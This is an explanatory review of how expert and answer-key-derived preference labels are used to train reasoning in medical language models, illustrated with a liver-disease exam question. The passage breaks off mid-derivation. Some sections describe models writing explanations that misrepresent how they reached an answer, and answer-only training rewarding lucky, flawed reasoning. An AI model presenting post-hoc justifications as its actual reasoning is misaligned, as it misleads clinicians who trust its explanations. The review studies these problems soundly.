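# Expert Feedback and Automatically Derived Preference Labels for Training Reasoning in Language Models

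## Preference labels, reasoning and what counts as a good explanation

A preference label records which of two responses to the same question is better. The two responses and their label form a preference pair. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these labels in bulk and train models on them, so that a model becomes more likely to write responses like the preferred one and less likely to write responses like the other. Many responses now contain reasoning. For example, a model may write out its grounds for a diagnosis before it names the disease. Labels on such responses shape the explanations the model will write later, so it matters who or what chooses the better response.

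In medicine, a clinician can read two explanations and pick the better one, or a program can compare each final answer with an answer key and prefer the response that matches. The program costs far less than a clinician's time, but it checks only the final answer, while the clinician can judge the reasoning. Kawakami, Suzuki and Iwasawa (2025), in *Stabilizing Reasoning in Medical LLMs with Continued Pretraining and Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained a Japanese medical model on labels they had generated semi-automatically. They suggest that expert feedback might improve the reasoning further, but say it would need to be made scalable. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to use limited expert attention to supervise more output than experts could check unaided.

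An expert label comes from a qualified person who has read the response. An automatic label is one that a program computes without a person reading the response, using an answer key, other outputs sampled from the model, or the verdict of a model judge (a language model that grades another model's work). An answer-derived label is an automatic label that depends only on whether the final answer matches the key.

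### One exam question, four responses

An exam question reproduced by Kawakami and colleagues shows how much the two kinds of label can differ. It goes roughly like this. A 45-year-old woman who drinks no alcohol has had abnormal liver tests at two consecutive yearly health checks. Her physical examination is normal. AST and ALT, enzymes that leak out of damaged liver cells, are high, at 62 and 106 U/L. ALP and γ-GTP, which rise mainly when something is wrong with the bile ducts, are normal, at 200 and 35 U/L. Which two autoantibodies (antibodies against the body's own tissue) would help with the diagnosis: (a) antinuclear, (b) anti-ENA, (c) anti-Jo-1, (d) anti-smooth muscle or (e) antimitochondrial?

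The answer key lists a and d. The enzyme pattern suggests autoimmune hepatitis, in which the immune system attacks the liver, and those two antibodies are markers of it. Antimitochondrial antibody is a marker of primary biliary cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts, and anti-Jo-1 is a marker of polymyositis, a muscle disease. Here are four invented responses.

| Response | Final answer | Reasoning |
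|---|---|---|
| A | a, d (right) | AST and ALT are high while ALP and γ-GTP are normal, so the damage is in the liver cells and not the bile ducts. She does not drink. Autoimmune hepatitis fits, and antinuclear and anti-smooth muscle antibodies are its markers. Antimitochondrial antibody would point to primary biliary cholangitis, which usually raises ALP. |
| B | a, d (right) | An ALP of 200 is high, so the bile ducts are diseased. This is primary biliary cholangitis, and its markers are antinuclear and anti-smooth muscle antibodies. |
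| C | a, e (wrong) | AST and ALT are high while ALP and γ-GTP are normal, so the damage is in the liver cells. She does not drink. Autoimmune hepatitis fits, and its markers are antinuclear and antimitochondrial antibodies. |
| D | b, c (wrong) | Her muscle weakness and high AST point to polymyositis. Anti-ENA and anti-Jo-1 antibodies are its markers. |

B makes two mistakes that happen to cancel out. The upper limit for ALP in this question is 260, so 200 is normal, and the marker of primary biliary cholangitis is the antimitochondrial antibody. C is wrong only in its last step. D relies on an unrecorded symptom.

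Four responses make six pairs. This is how an answer key and a clinician would label them:

| Pair | Preferred under the answer key | Preferred by a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | no label | A |
| A and C | A | A |
| A and D | A | A |
| B and C | B | B or C |
| B and D | B | B |
| C and D | no label | C |

The answer key gives no preference label for A versus B, where both answers match it, or for C versus D, where neither does. A clinician can rank the two responses in each pair without much trouble.

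B and C are the hardest pair to rank. A doctor who believed B would order the right blood tests but take a positive result as confirming the wrong disease, which needs different treatment. C names the right disease but gets one of the two tests wrong. Many clinicians would probably rank C higher, but one thinking mainly about which tests the laboratory runs that afternoon could reasonably keep B ahead.

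The number of response pairs an answer key can rank depends on how many responses are right and how many are wrong. Four responses form six pairs, and the key can rank four of them if two responses are right, three if three are right, and none if all four are right. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) builds pairs from right and wrong answers in this way and skips any question whose responses are all right or all wrong. As a model gets better at an exam, fewer of the exam's questions can therefore provide answer-derived pairs.

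### How a pair changes the model

Labellers disagree with one another and make slips, so the mathematics treats a preference as a matter of probability. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is a close relative of chess ratings. It supposes that each response $y$ to a question $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$. If two responses have the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, a labeller prefers the first with probability

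$$\sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%.

One way to use the formula is to train a reward model, a separate network that takes in a question and a response and estimates the response's score. Training adjusts the network until the gaps between its estimates fit the recorded preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the procedure. Labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so a clinician who ranks A to D supplies all six. The finished reward model can score responses that no labeller has seen. The language model then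 learns from these scores by reinforcement learning, in which it generates responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to leave the separate reward model out. They start from the aim that reinforcement learning already had: a high reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from a reference model. The best possible model under that aim has a known form. It takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that formula for the reward gives

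$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the best model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, and $Z(x)$ the rescaling factor, a sum over every possible response that is far too expensive to compute. It depends only on the question, though, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same question, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), a quantity that training pushes down. Its building block is the change in a response's log-probability since the reference model:

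$$h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

For one preference pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)$$

and training lowers the average of this over all the pairs. The question is $x$, the preferred response is $y_w$ (for winner) and the other is $y_l$ (for loser). $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, with $\theta$ standing for its adjustable parameters, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage of training. A larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to the reference. Each update pushes towards a higher probability for the winner and a lower one for the loser, and pushes harder when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round.

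Because only the gap between the two responses enters the loss, DPO has a side effect. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and suppose that training raises the log-probability of the winner by 5 and lowers that of the loser by 5. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31. It drops to exactly the same 0.31 if the winner's log-probability *falls* by 5 and the loser's by 15, and in that case the model has become about 150 times less likely to write the explanation that the labeller preferred. Pang and colleagues deal with this by adding a term that keeps the winner likely. For one pair, their reasoning preference optimization (RPO) uses

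$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the winner in tokens (words or pieces of words), counting reasoning and answer together, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. The term grows whenever the winner becomes less likely, so a falling winner now costs something. Dividing by length stops long explanations from dominating merely because they contain more tokens.

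The added term also makes the winner's content matter more. With answer-derived labels, every winner has the right answer. But a clinician would sensibly prefer C to D, and training on that label with RPO raises the probability of a text that names the wrong antibody. Plain DPO only trains the model to raise C's probability relative to D's. Anyone training with RPO on expert labels would have to leave such pairs out, correct C's last line first, or switch off the added term for them.

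Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, works from scores and needs no pairs. The model writes a group of responses to one question, and a reward model or an answer-checking program gives each response $i$ a score $r_i$. The algorithm turns the scores into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

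Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, with limits on how much the model can change. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that comparing responses with each other saves memory, because an older method needed another network to estimate how well the model should have done.

The answer key gives the four liver responses scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. Training therefore reinforces the sentence in B that wrongly says a normal ALP is high as much as the best sentence in A, and it penalizes C's correct reading of the enzymes as much as D's imaginary weakness. If a clinician had instead scored the responses 1.0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0, the advantages would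 be roughly +1.5, −0.4, +0.1 and −1.2, and training would discourage B. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with a separate reward at the end of each reasoning step, which requires step labels that mark individual steps as right or wrong.

### Four meanings of reasoning quality

When a clinician prefers response A to response B, it is unclear exactly what they have judged. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), a review of scoring instruments, starts from the fact that medical educators have no agreed definition of clinical reasoning. People who write about language models use "reasoning quality" for at least four properties, and a response can have some of them without the others.

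A correct final answer is the easiest of these to check and the weakest evidence of reasoning. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, distinguish reasoning from memorisation, where a model reproduces text it has seen before, and from what they call comprehension, where a familiar association is enough. A model could answer the liver question in either of these ways. It could reproduce "a, d" if it had seen the question in training, or, if it had often seen "autoimmune hepatitis" next to "anti-smooth muscle", it could match the phrases without considering the enzymes. It seems clearer to call this property "answer correctness" and keep "reasoning quality" for the other three.

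Soundness concerns the reasoning steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) distinguish errors in answers from errors in steps. Their final-answer error rate is the share of problems that the model answers wrongly. Their trace error rate is the share of correctly answered problems whose written reasoning has at least one wrong step. B is a trace error, while C and D count only as answer errors. They report the two rates separately because anyone with an answer key can filter out wrong answers, but bad reasoning behind a right answer is much harder to catch.

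Wrong steps are often harder to identify in medicine than in school mathematics, because a diagnosis rarely follows from the findings by strict logic. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo therefore assess whether each inference is clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point. They also score completeness. The answer "Autoimmune hepatitis, so a and d", for example, contains no false step but omits the enzyme pattern that decides the case. Under their rubric, a response that reaches the same conclusion by a different valid route should not lose marks.

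Another criterion is faithfulness to evidence, meaning whether the evidence supports each claim. Under the same rubric, raters must distinguish findings in the record, inferences from those findings, and general medical knowledge, and must count a plausible finding that appears nowhere in the record as unsupported. D's muscle weakness is one such finding. If it were real, inferring a muscle disease from it would be quite reasonable, so the fault lies in the premise and not in the inference. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey of ways to grade written reasoning, calls this property groundedness and separates it from validity for a similar reason, while noting that one step can fail on several criteria at once.

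How useful an explanation is depends on its reader. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey of medical reasoning in language models, links the quality of explanations to trust, error detection and clinical decisions, and calls for systems to acknowledge what they do not know. A's remark about the antimitochondrial antibody is useful to a doctor because it identifies which result would change the diagnosis. A could be improved by noting that nothing in the case rules out viral hepatitis, which a doctor treating the patient would want to know. Clinicians can also reasonably disagree, since there is often more than one defensible plan for the same patient.

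*MedGuideX* (2026), which trains a model on clinical guidelines, had a physician compare explanations from two models for 30 cases that both had diagnosed correctly. The explanations were anonymous and shown in random order, and the physician judged faithfulness to evidence, validity, completeness and clarity separately. An answer key could not have ranked any of the 30 pairs, because both diagnoses were correct. An ordinary preference label would have recorded only which explanation was better overall. If one explanation is sounder and the other clearer, the labeller has to decide how much each quality counts, and only the overall choice goes into the loss.

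### Whether the explanation shows how the model got there

A response can do well on all of this and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. The model might settle on "a, d" from memory and then write A to justify it, and a reader would see the same text as if the model had worked from the enzymes. Jiang and colleagues' rubric therefore refers to "expressed" clinical reasoning, meaning what a reader can observe in the response, and they do not take a high score as evidence about the process inside the model. Researchers also call the match between explanation and process faithfulness, which can be confused with faithfulness to evidence, the match between a claim and its source.

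A researcher has to intervene to find out whether a model used its stated reasoning, because a closer reading cannot show this. The researcher might delete one step or change a laboratory value, then see whether the answer changes. The result can still be ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues point out in their review that if the answer stays the same after a step is deleted, the model may not have used that step, or the remaining text may have already contained the same information. A clinician who prefers A to B has compared two texts, and training on that preference makes the model more likely to produce texts like A. Even a good clinician's label cannot establish whether the model will use the ALP value to reach its answer.

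## Building preference pairs from answer keys and model outputs

An answer key cannot rank A against B in the liver question. To handle such cases, researchers have added existing human-written explanations, explanations from a stronger model, deliberately corrupted copies of good explanations, and scores from a model judge.

### A recipe from school mathematics

The method behind the Japanese medical model was first used on grade-school math word problems. In 2024, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University had Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model, write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems from the GSM8K collection. A program checked the final numbers against the answer key and matched right solutions with wrong ones, ten pairs to a problem, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with the RPO loss, had the new model write fresh solutions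 to the same problems, and repeated the cycle. In later rounds they made the sampling more random, hoping that the improved model would still produce enough wrong answers to pair.

Accuracy on unseen problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round and to 81.6% after four, though the last round added only half a point. A second round using new solutions from the updated model raised accuracy to 78.0%, while doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised it only to 74.8%.

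The same paper compares RPO with two simpler methods, plain DPO and supervised fine-tuning, which here trains the model to reproduce only the winning responses. The comparison covers GSM8K, the multiple-choice science questions of ARC-Challenge and the competition problems of MATH.

| Training (one round) | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on winners | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
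| Plain DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| RPO | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

Training the model to imitate the preferred responses worked better than plain DPO in mathematics but worse on the science questions. RPO, which combines this imitation with a contrast between preferred and rejected responses, performed best on all three benchmarks.

The science questions are the closest to a medical exam, and they have a weakness that arithmetic mostly lacks. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and the reasoning it wrote before a correct guess then counts as a winner. Pang and colleagues point this out and note that accuracy improved anyway. These lucky winners are concentrated in the questions the model knows least about. If it guesses every time, 30 responses to a question will contain about seven or eight right answers, all with worthless reasoning. The chance of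 a correct guess is 20% on a medical exam question that asks for one option out of five, and 10% on the liver question, which asks for two out of five.

For some GSM8K problems, none of the model's 30 solutions was right. Pang and colleagues added the dataset's human-written solution to the winners for these problems so that they could still yield pairs. Human-written solutions played a small part in their method, but in the medical version, human-written explanations ranked highest.

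### Adding a verified explanation

Kawakami and colleagues, at the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, built Preferred-MedLLM-Qwen-72B from Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose open model with 72 billion parameters. They began with continued pretraining, which means more of the next-word prediction that a model learns from in the first place, on Japanese medical text. That text included explanations of past questions from the national medical licensing exam. Then they made preference pairs from exam questions up to 2017:

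1. They showed the model three worked examples, each with a question, its options, an explanation and an answer, followed by a new exam question. The model wrote an explanation and then an answer.
2. A program compared the answer with the key and sorted the response as correct or incorrect.
3. They took a verified explanation of the same question and attached the correct answer to it.
4. They formed pairs from the order verified explanation > correct output > incorrect output.
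5. They trained the model on the pairs for one epoch (a single pass through the data) with the RPO loss. This stage ran on two A100 graphics processors.

The human-written explanation printed for the liver question (V) can serve as an example of the top tier. V interprets the enzymes much as A does and arrives at autoimmune hepatitis. It then names the diseases that each remaining antibody marks and adds that patients with autoimmune hepatitis may also have Sjögren's syndrome or Hashimoto's disease. It also mentions that insurance does not cover the anti-ENA test.

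V and the four invented responses make ten possible pairs, and the ranking labels eight of them.

| Source of the label | Pairs (preferred first) | Would a clinician agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Verified over correct | V–A, V–B | Clearly on V–B; V–A is partly a matter of taste |
| Verified over incorrect | V–C, V–D | Yes |
| Correct over incorrect | A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D | Yes, except perhaps on B–C |
| No label | A and B, C and D | Would prefer A to B and C to D |

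A and B still have identical records: each loses to V and beats C and D. The verified explanation therefore adds labels, but none of them directly marks A's reasoning as good and B's as bad. Because V and A both treat an ALP of 200 as normal, training that makes V more likely could also indirectly favour A's reading over B's. Finding out how far this carries over to other questions would require evidence beyond exam scores.

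### What the ablation measured

Kawakami and colleagues tested the model on the licensing exams from 2018 to 2022, which came after every exam they had trained on. They ran each model on the exams twice, once with answers only and once with an explanation before each answer. The score is the share of available points. The first five rows below come from an ablation, in which researchers remove or replace parts of a method to see what each contributes.

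| Model | Answer only | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.802 | 0.710 | −0.092 |
| RPO without continued pretraining | 0.838 | 0.807 | −0.031 |
| Continued pretraining | 0.867 | 0.834 | −0.033 |
| Continued pretraining, then DPO | 0.868 | 0.848 | −0.020 |
| Continued pretraining, then RPO | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.802 | 0.822 | +0.020 |
| GPT-4o | 0.866 | 0.881 | +0.015 |

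The paper's main result is that the original model lost more than nine points when it had to explain its answers, while the finished model lost none. This matters for a tool that has to show its reasoning to doctors. After continued pretraining, preference training made almost no difference to answer-only scores, but it improved scores when the model had to explain its answers.

The right-hand score (with an explanation) rose 15.8 points from the original model to the finished one. Continued pretraining added 12.4 of those points, DPO another 1.4, and the change from DPO to RPO the last 2.0. This split depends on the order of the stages, since RPO applied directly to the original model added 9.7 points. The paper gives a single score for each setting and no margin of error, so the difference between DPO and RPO is at best weak evidence that RPO works better.

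RPO differs from DPO only in the term that keeps winners likely, and Kawakami and colleagues gave that term a weight of $\alpha = 10$, where Pang and colleagues had used 1. A short calculation shows how much this changes. The upward pull that each part of the loss exerts on the winner's log-probability is

$$\underbrace{\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big)}_{\text{DPO}} \quad\text{and}\quad \underbrace{\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}}_{\text{added term}}$$

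Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, as in the GSM8K experiments, and the winner has 200 tokens. At the start of training, the pull from DPO is 0.05. The pull from the added term is 0.005 if $\alpha$ is 1 and 0.05 if $\alpha$ is 10. Once the model has learned to separate the pair by 30 units of log-probability, the pull from DPO has fallen to about 0.005, while the pull from the added term is unchanged. With $\alpha = 10$, much of this training is imitation of the winners, and in the liver example V is the winner in half of the pairs.

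This makes it hard to attribute the result to the answer-derived labels. The ablation doesn't include a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on the verified explanations in the same format, or one trained on correct and incorrect outputs without the top tier. Either might have scored close to 0.868. The verified explanations were also in the pretraining text, so the model trained on them twice, the second time in the test's format.

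### Stable answers and good explanations

The scores in the right-hand column measure how often the model answers correctly when it writes an explanation first. Nobody graded the explanations, so the finished model would have scored the same if it had written explanation B instead of A on every question.

Accuracy can also fall because a model that has only learned to continue text wanders, stops early or puts its answer in the wrong form when it has to write a paragraph first. The published scores do not separate these failures from bad reasoning. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-72B has had general training in answering requests but no special medical training, and its score rose from 0.802 to 0.822 when it explained its answers. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which are also chat models, all did slightly better with explanations too. Preference training therefore probably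 fixed, in part, a weakness of base models that ordinary instruction tuning also fixes. Kawakami and colleagues note that they did not try combining RPO with instruction tuning.

The finished model also led GPT-4o only when neither had to explain its answers, by 0.868 to 0.866. With explanations, GPT-4o led by 1.3 points. The gap was wider on the 2025 exam. In a comparison the University of Tokyo published in March 2026, Preferred-MedLLM-Qwen-72B scored 82.0%, GPT-4o 88.5%, OpenAI's o1 92.8% and the university's own medical model 93.3%. The university was presenting a competing model, and differences in prompting could account for part of the gap. Still, the near-tie on the older exams does not seem to have carried over to newer questions.

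The RPO stage did no visible harm outside the licensing exam. On Japanese translations of four other medical question sets, it raised the average score from 0.710 to 0.716, mostly because the MedQA score rose from 0.669 to 0.684.

For the top tier, Kawakami and colleagues assume that the verified explanations reason better than the model's own. That is plausible, but V also differs from A in having a human author, going through the options in order, and including the remark about insurance. DPO trains on all of these differences together, so a model can lower the loss by learning to write like a Japanese exam guide. If every verified explanation is written that way, the style may be the easiest thing to learn.

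The pipeline also depends on expert work, even though it derives its preference labels automatically. People had to write the exam questions, settle the answer key, and write and check an explanation for each question. They did this without seeing B. The expert feedback that the team leaves to future work would differ in one respect, because a clinician would read the model's own output and could point out that B is wrong about the ALP.

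### How much the correctness label adds

If the answer key supplies the useful information in these pairs, reversing its labels should make training less effective. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in mathematics, where a program can check answers reliably. They sampled solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter model by DPO. From the same 3,500 problems, they built four sets of pairs (preferred solution first): right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right.

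All four sets of preference pairs improved the model's mathematics score, which started at about 71.1%. Preferring right solutions to wrong ones gave the best result, 73.0%, and preferring one wrong solution to another gave the worst, 71.9%. Even training on reversed labels helped, with a result between those two. On science and engineering questions outside mathematics, the four scores were between 56.6% and 57.3%, and the two sets whose rejected solutions were wrong did slightly better than the others.

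Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the correctness of the answer. Their reversed pairs do not quite establish this. Both solutions in each pair came from the same model, so when both are right, there is no obvious reason for the preferred one to be better on average, and no clear quality gap for the student to learn from. Some of the gain may come from preference training itself, almost regardless of how the pairs are labeled. The differences are also small enough that a repeat run might change the ranking of the results.

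Comparing a model before and after training on answer-derived pairs cannot show that the labels helped. Showing that requires a control model trained on the same responses with shuffled or reversed labels, which the medical ablations in this section do not include.

A further experiment better supports the idea that reasoning quality matters. Lee and colleagues paired solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model with solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model and always labeled the larger model's solution as preferred. A model judge then scored both solutions from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factuality, computational precision and step coherence, meaning whether each step follows from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest score gaps matched or beat training on all 16,500, and step coherence was the most consistently useful criterion for choosing pairs. A model judge that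 scores the steps can therefore identify the most useful training pairs, at least in mathematics.

They also found that the answer key was unnecessary in one setting. Training the student to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to a 3-billion-parameter model's, based only on which model wrote them, improved it about as much as training on checked pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. Imitating the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made the student worse, so the improvement came from the contrast between the two models' solutions.

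### Pairs from a stronger model

In *Gaokerena*, Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026) combined that kind of label with an answer key to train Gaokerena-R, a Persian medical model. They wanted a model small enough to run on ordinary computers, so that patient data could stay in the clinic. The student was Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a much larger DeepSeek reasoning model. They used multiple-choice medical questions in two ways.

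In teacher-written pairs, the student first answers a question incorrectly. The teacher receives the correct answer and writes an explanation that leads to it. The teacher's text is labeled as preferred to the student's.

In self-correction pairs, the teacher instead writes a criticism that points to the student's conceptual error without revealing the answer. The student tries again, and if the new answer is right, the second attempt is preferred to the first. Response C suits this method well. If the teacher says that the student confused the markers of two liver diseases, the student might keep its sound reading of the enzymes and change only the last line. The two attempts would then differ in little besides the mistake, whereas a pair with a teacher's explanation also differs in vocabulary, length and order.

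Self-correction seldom succeeded, though, so roughly 95% of the final 11,000 pairs were teacher-written and the rest self-corrected. The preferred texts averaged about 180 tokens and the rejected ones about 230, for totals of about 2 million and 2.5 million tokens. A student model trained on these pairs could therefore have learned to favor shorter answers along with any medical knowledge.

Ghassabi and colleagues call the teacher's explanations expert-level, but no clinician helped make the pairs. The teacher was also given the answer before it wrote, which guarantees that the explanation ends with the right answer but makes it more likely to be worked backwards from that answer. B could be such an explanation, because it starts from "a, d" and then names a disease that fits them.

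Whether the training helped depends on how the models answer the questions. On a Persian translation of medical questions from the MMLU benchmark, Gaokerena-R scored 46.3% and the untrained student 46.6% when prompted to answer directly. Gaokerena-R reached 53.0% when it reasoned step by step, answered each question five times and took the majority answer, with the original student breaking ties. The main comparison is between this 53.0% and single direct answers from the other models, so it mixes the effect of preference training with that of voting. The voting procedure also takes about 190 seconds per question, compared with 10 for a direct answer. A fairer comparison drew five samples from each model and counted how often at least one of the first few was right. Gaokerena-R also led in this comparison in nearly every subject. Anatomy, which relies more on recall, was an exception.

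The project also includes a rare check of the models' factual claims. Despite its higher exam score, Gaokerena-R was no more accurate in these claims than Gaokerena-V, a sister model trained on medical articles and doctors' replies without preference pairs. A separate model judged the claims in answers to 1,600 questions and marked 18.0% of Gaokerena-R's and 17.7% of Gaokerena-V's as false or fabricated.

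### Ranking explanations that share an answer

None of these methods compares A directly with B. One way to get such a pair is to damage a good explanation on purpose. *Mind the Rarities* (2026), a study of rare skin diseases, does this with 5,583 chains of diagnostic reasoning from case reports. Each chain is the preferred response, and a language model writes the rejected one. For some pairs, the model builds cognitive biases into the reasoning so that the chain ends in a wrong diagnosis. For others, it keeps the diagnosis and the facts of the case but inserts three or four logical errors. Inserting errors into A this way could produce something very like B.

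The team also kept each wrong-diagnosis chain about as long as its partner, so that the model could not learn to prefer chains by length. However, the preferred chains come from doctors' case reports and the rejected ones from a model's rewriting, so the model being trained may still learn to tell them apart by authorship. Planted errors may also be cruder than the ones a model makes by itself. Still, the method labels the reasoning without requiring anyone to read the pairs.

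The other way is to let a model judge rank several explanations. Hsu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RPRO*, a method that they have since renamed RGPO, had a small model write five explanations for each medical question. The prompt supplied the correct answer, so the candidates differed mainly in their reasoning. A model judge scored each explanation for coverage of the important points, factual accuracy and redundancy. The program converted the scores to values between 0 and 1 and multiplied them:

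$$p_{\text{coverage}} \times p_{\text{accuracy}} \times (1 - p_{\text{redundancy}})$$

Because the scores are multiplied, a high score on one criterion cannot easily make up for a low score on another. An explanation with an accuracy of 0.2 cannot score above 0.2, however thorough it is. The method revises weak explanations, drops the lowest-ranked of the five and trains on the ranking of the other four. Part of the loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula to every pair in the ranking. Another part gives each explanation a reward based on its rank. With four explanations, the rewards are +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, from highest-ranked to lowest.

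A model with 1.1 billion parameters scored 62.0% on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts, after ranked training. It scored 60.9% after DPO on the same kind of material and 57.5% after supervised fine-tuning. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the scores were 27.9%, 25.8% and 24.8% respectively. Guessing among five options would give 20%, and even the best of these models got nearly three in four questions wrong. When weak explanations were not revised, ranked training gave 23.3% on the exam questions, which is lower than the scores for DPO and supervised fine-tuning with revision. The quality of the candidate explanations seems to have mattered at least as much as the ranking.

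In a sample that Hsu and colleagues print from their trained model, the answer matches the key, but the explanation assumes what it was supposed to show. The question is whether body mass index influences survival after surgery for stomach cancer. The model writes under "background knowledge" that it does, then repeats the claim under "final justification", citing the study's results. In the newer version of the paper, the team concedes that its judge can pass reasoning that is coherent but false, and that a model grading another model with similar biases may reinforce confident errors. They suggest bringing in clinicians at the riskiest points.

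### Physicians in the study, answer keys in the pairs

Medical journals have begun to publish comparisons of DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which readers could easily mistake for evidence about clinicians' preferences. The most relevant is *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* by Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), most of whom are physicians or researchers at Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania. They fine-tuned two small open models on four kinds of clinical task, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. These are the pairs they used and the results for Llama 3 8B, one of the two models.

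| Task | Preferred response | Rejected response | Before training → supervised → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising urinary tract infection | Physician's diagnosis | The other diagnosis | 0.63 → 0.98 → 0.95 (F1) |
| Triage: who should reply to a patient's message | One physician's choice | The other choice | 0.55 → 0.58 → 0.74 (F1) |
| Triage: how urgent the message is | One physician's choice | The other choice | 0.81 → 0.79 → 0.91 (F1) |
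| Clinical reasoning | Correct exam answer | A random wrong option | 7% → 28% → 36% |
| Summarising discharge notes | GPT-4's summary | Llama 2's summary | 4.11 → 4.21 → 4.34 (out of 5) |

(F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms.)

DPO after supervised fine-tuning helped in most of the harder tasks but took two to four times the computing time. The second model, Mistral 7B, showed a similar pattern. Its clinical reasoning score rose from 22% to 33% with supervised fine-tuning and then to 40% with DPO, though DPO did not improve its judgement of urgency. The study is therefore fair evidence that rejected examples are useful even with fewer than 5,000 training cases, about what a single hospital might collect.

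The study by Savage and colleagues gives no evidence about clinicians comparing explanations, because none of its pairs came from such a comparison. Each "clinical reasoning" pair contains only a right exam option and a wrong one, with no reasoning. Savage and colleagues propose that DPO allows deeper comprehension, whereas supervised fine-tuning strengthens word associations. A simpler explanation could also be that examiners write wrong options to attract candidates who half know the material, so a model trained against those options learns which tempting answers to avoid. For the summaries, GPT-4 both wrote the preferred examples and graded the results, so its grades may simply reflect a match with its own style.

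Physicians supplied or checked the labels for the two classification tasks. For the reasoning task, at least two physicians graded each answer to the 410 test questions, and they agreed on 97.2% of the questions. They were judging only whether a short answer was equivalent to the one in the key, which is much easier to agree on than which of two explanations is better.

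## What rewarding only the final answer does to explanations

A developer can also train on an answer key without making preference pairs, by running GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This method became established in mathematics and programming, where calculators and compilers can also check the intermediate steps. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Med-REFL* that medicine has no such easy check, because validating a clinical argument usually takes an expert or a search through unstructured databases. The reward in medicine therefore often depends only on the final answer.

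### Why a lucky explanation gets full credit

As the liver example showed, GRPO on an answer key reinforces B as strongly as A. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, set out why the training signal cannot separate them. A model that writes an explanation $r$ and then an answer $a$ to a question $x$ gives the whole response the probability

$$\pi(r, a \mid x) = \pi(r \mid x)\;\pi(a \mid x, r)$$

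Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the update for a response with reward $R$ is

$$R\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(r \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(a \mid x, r)\big]$$

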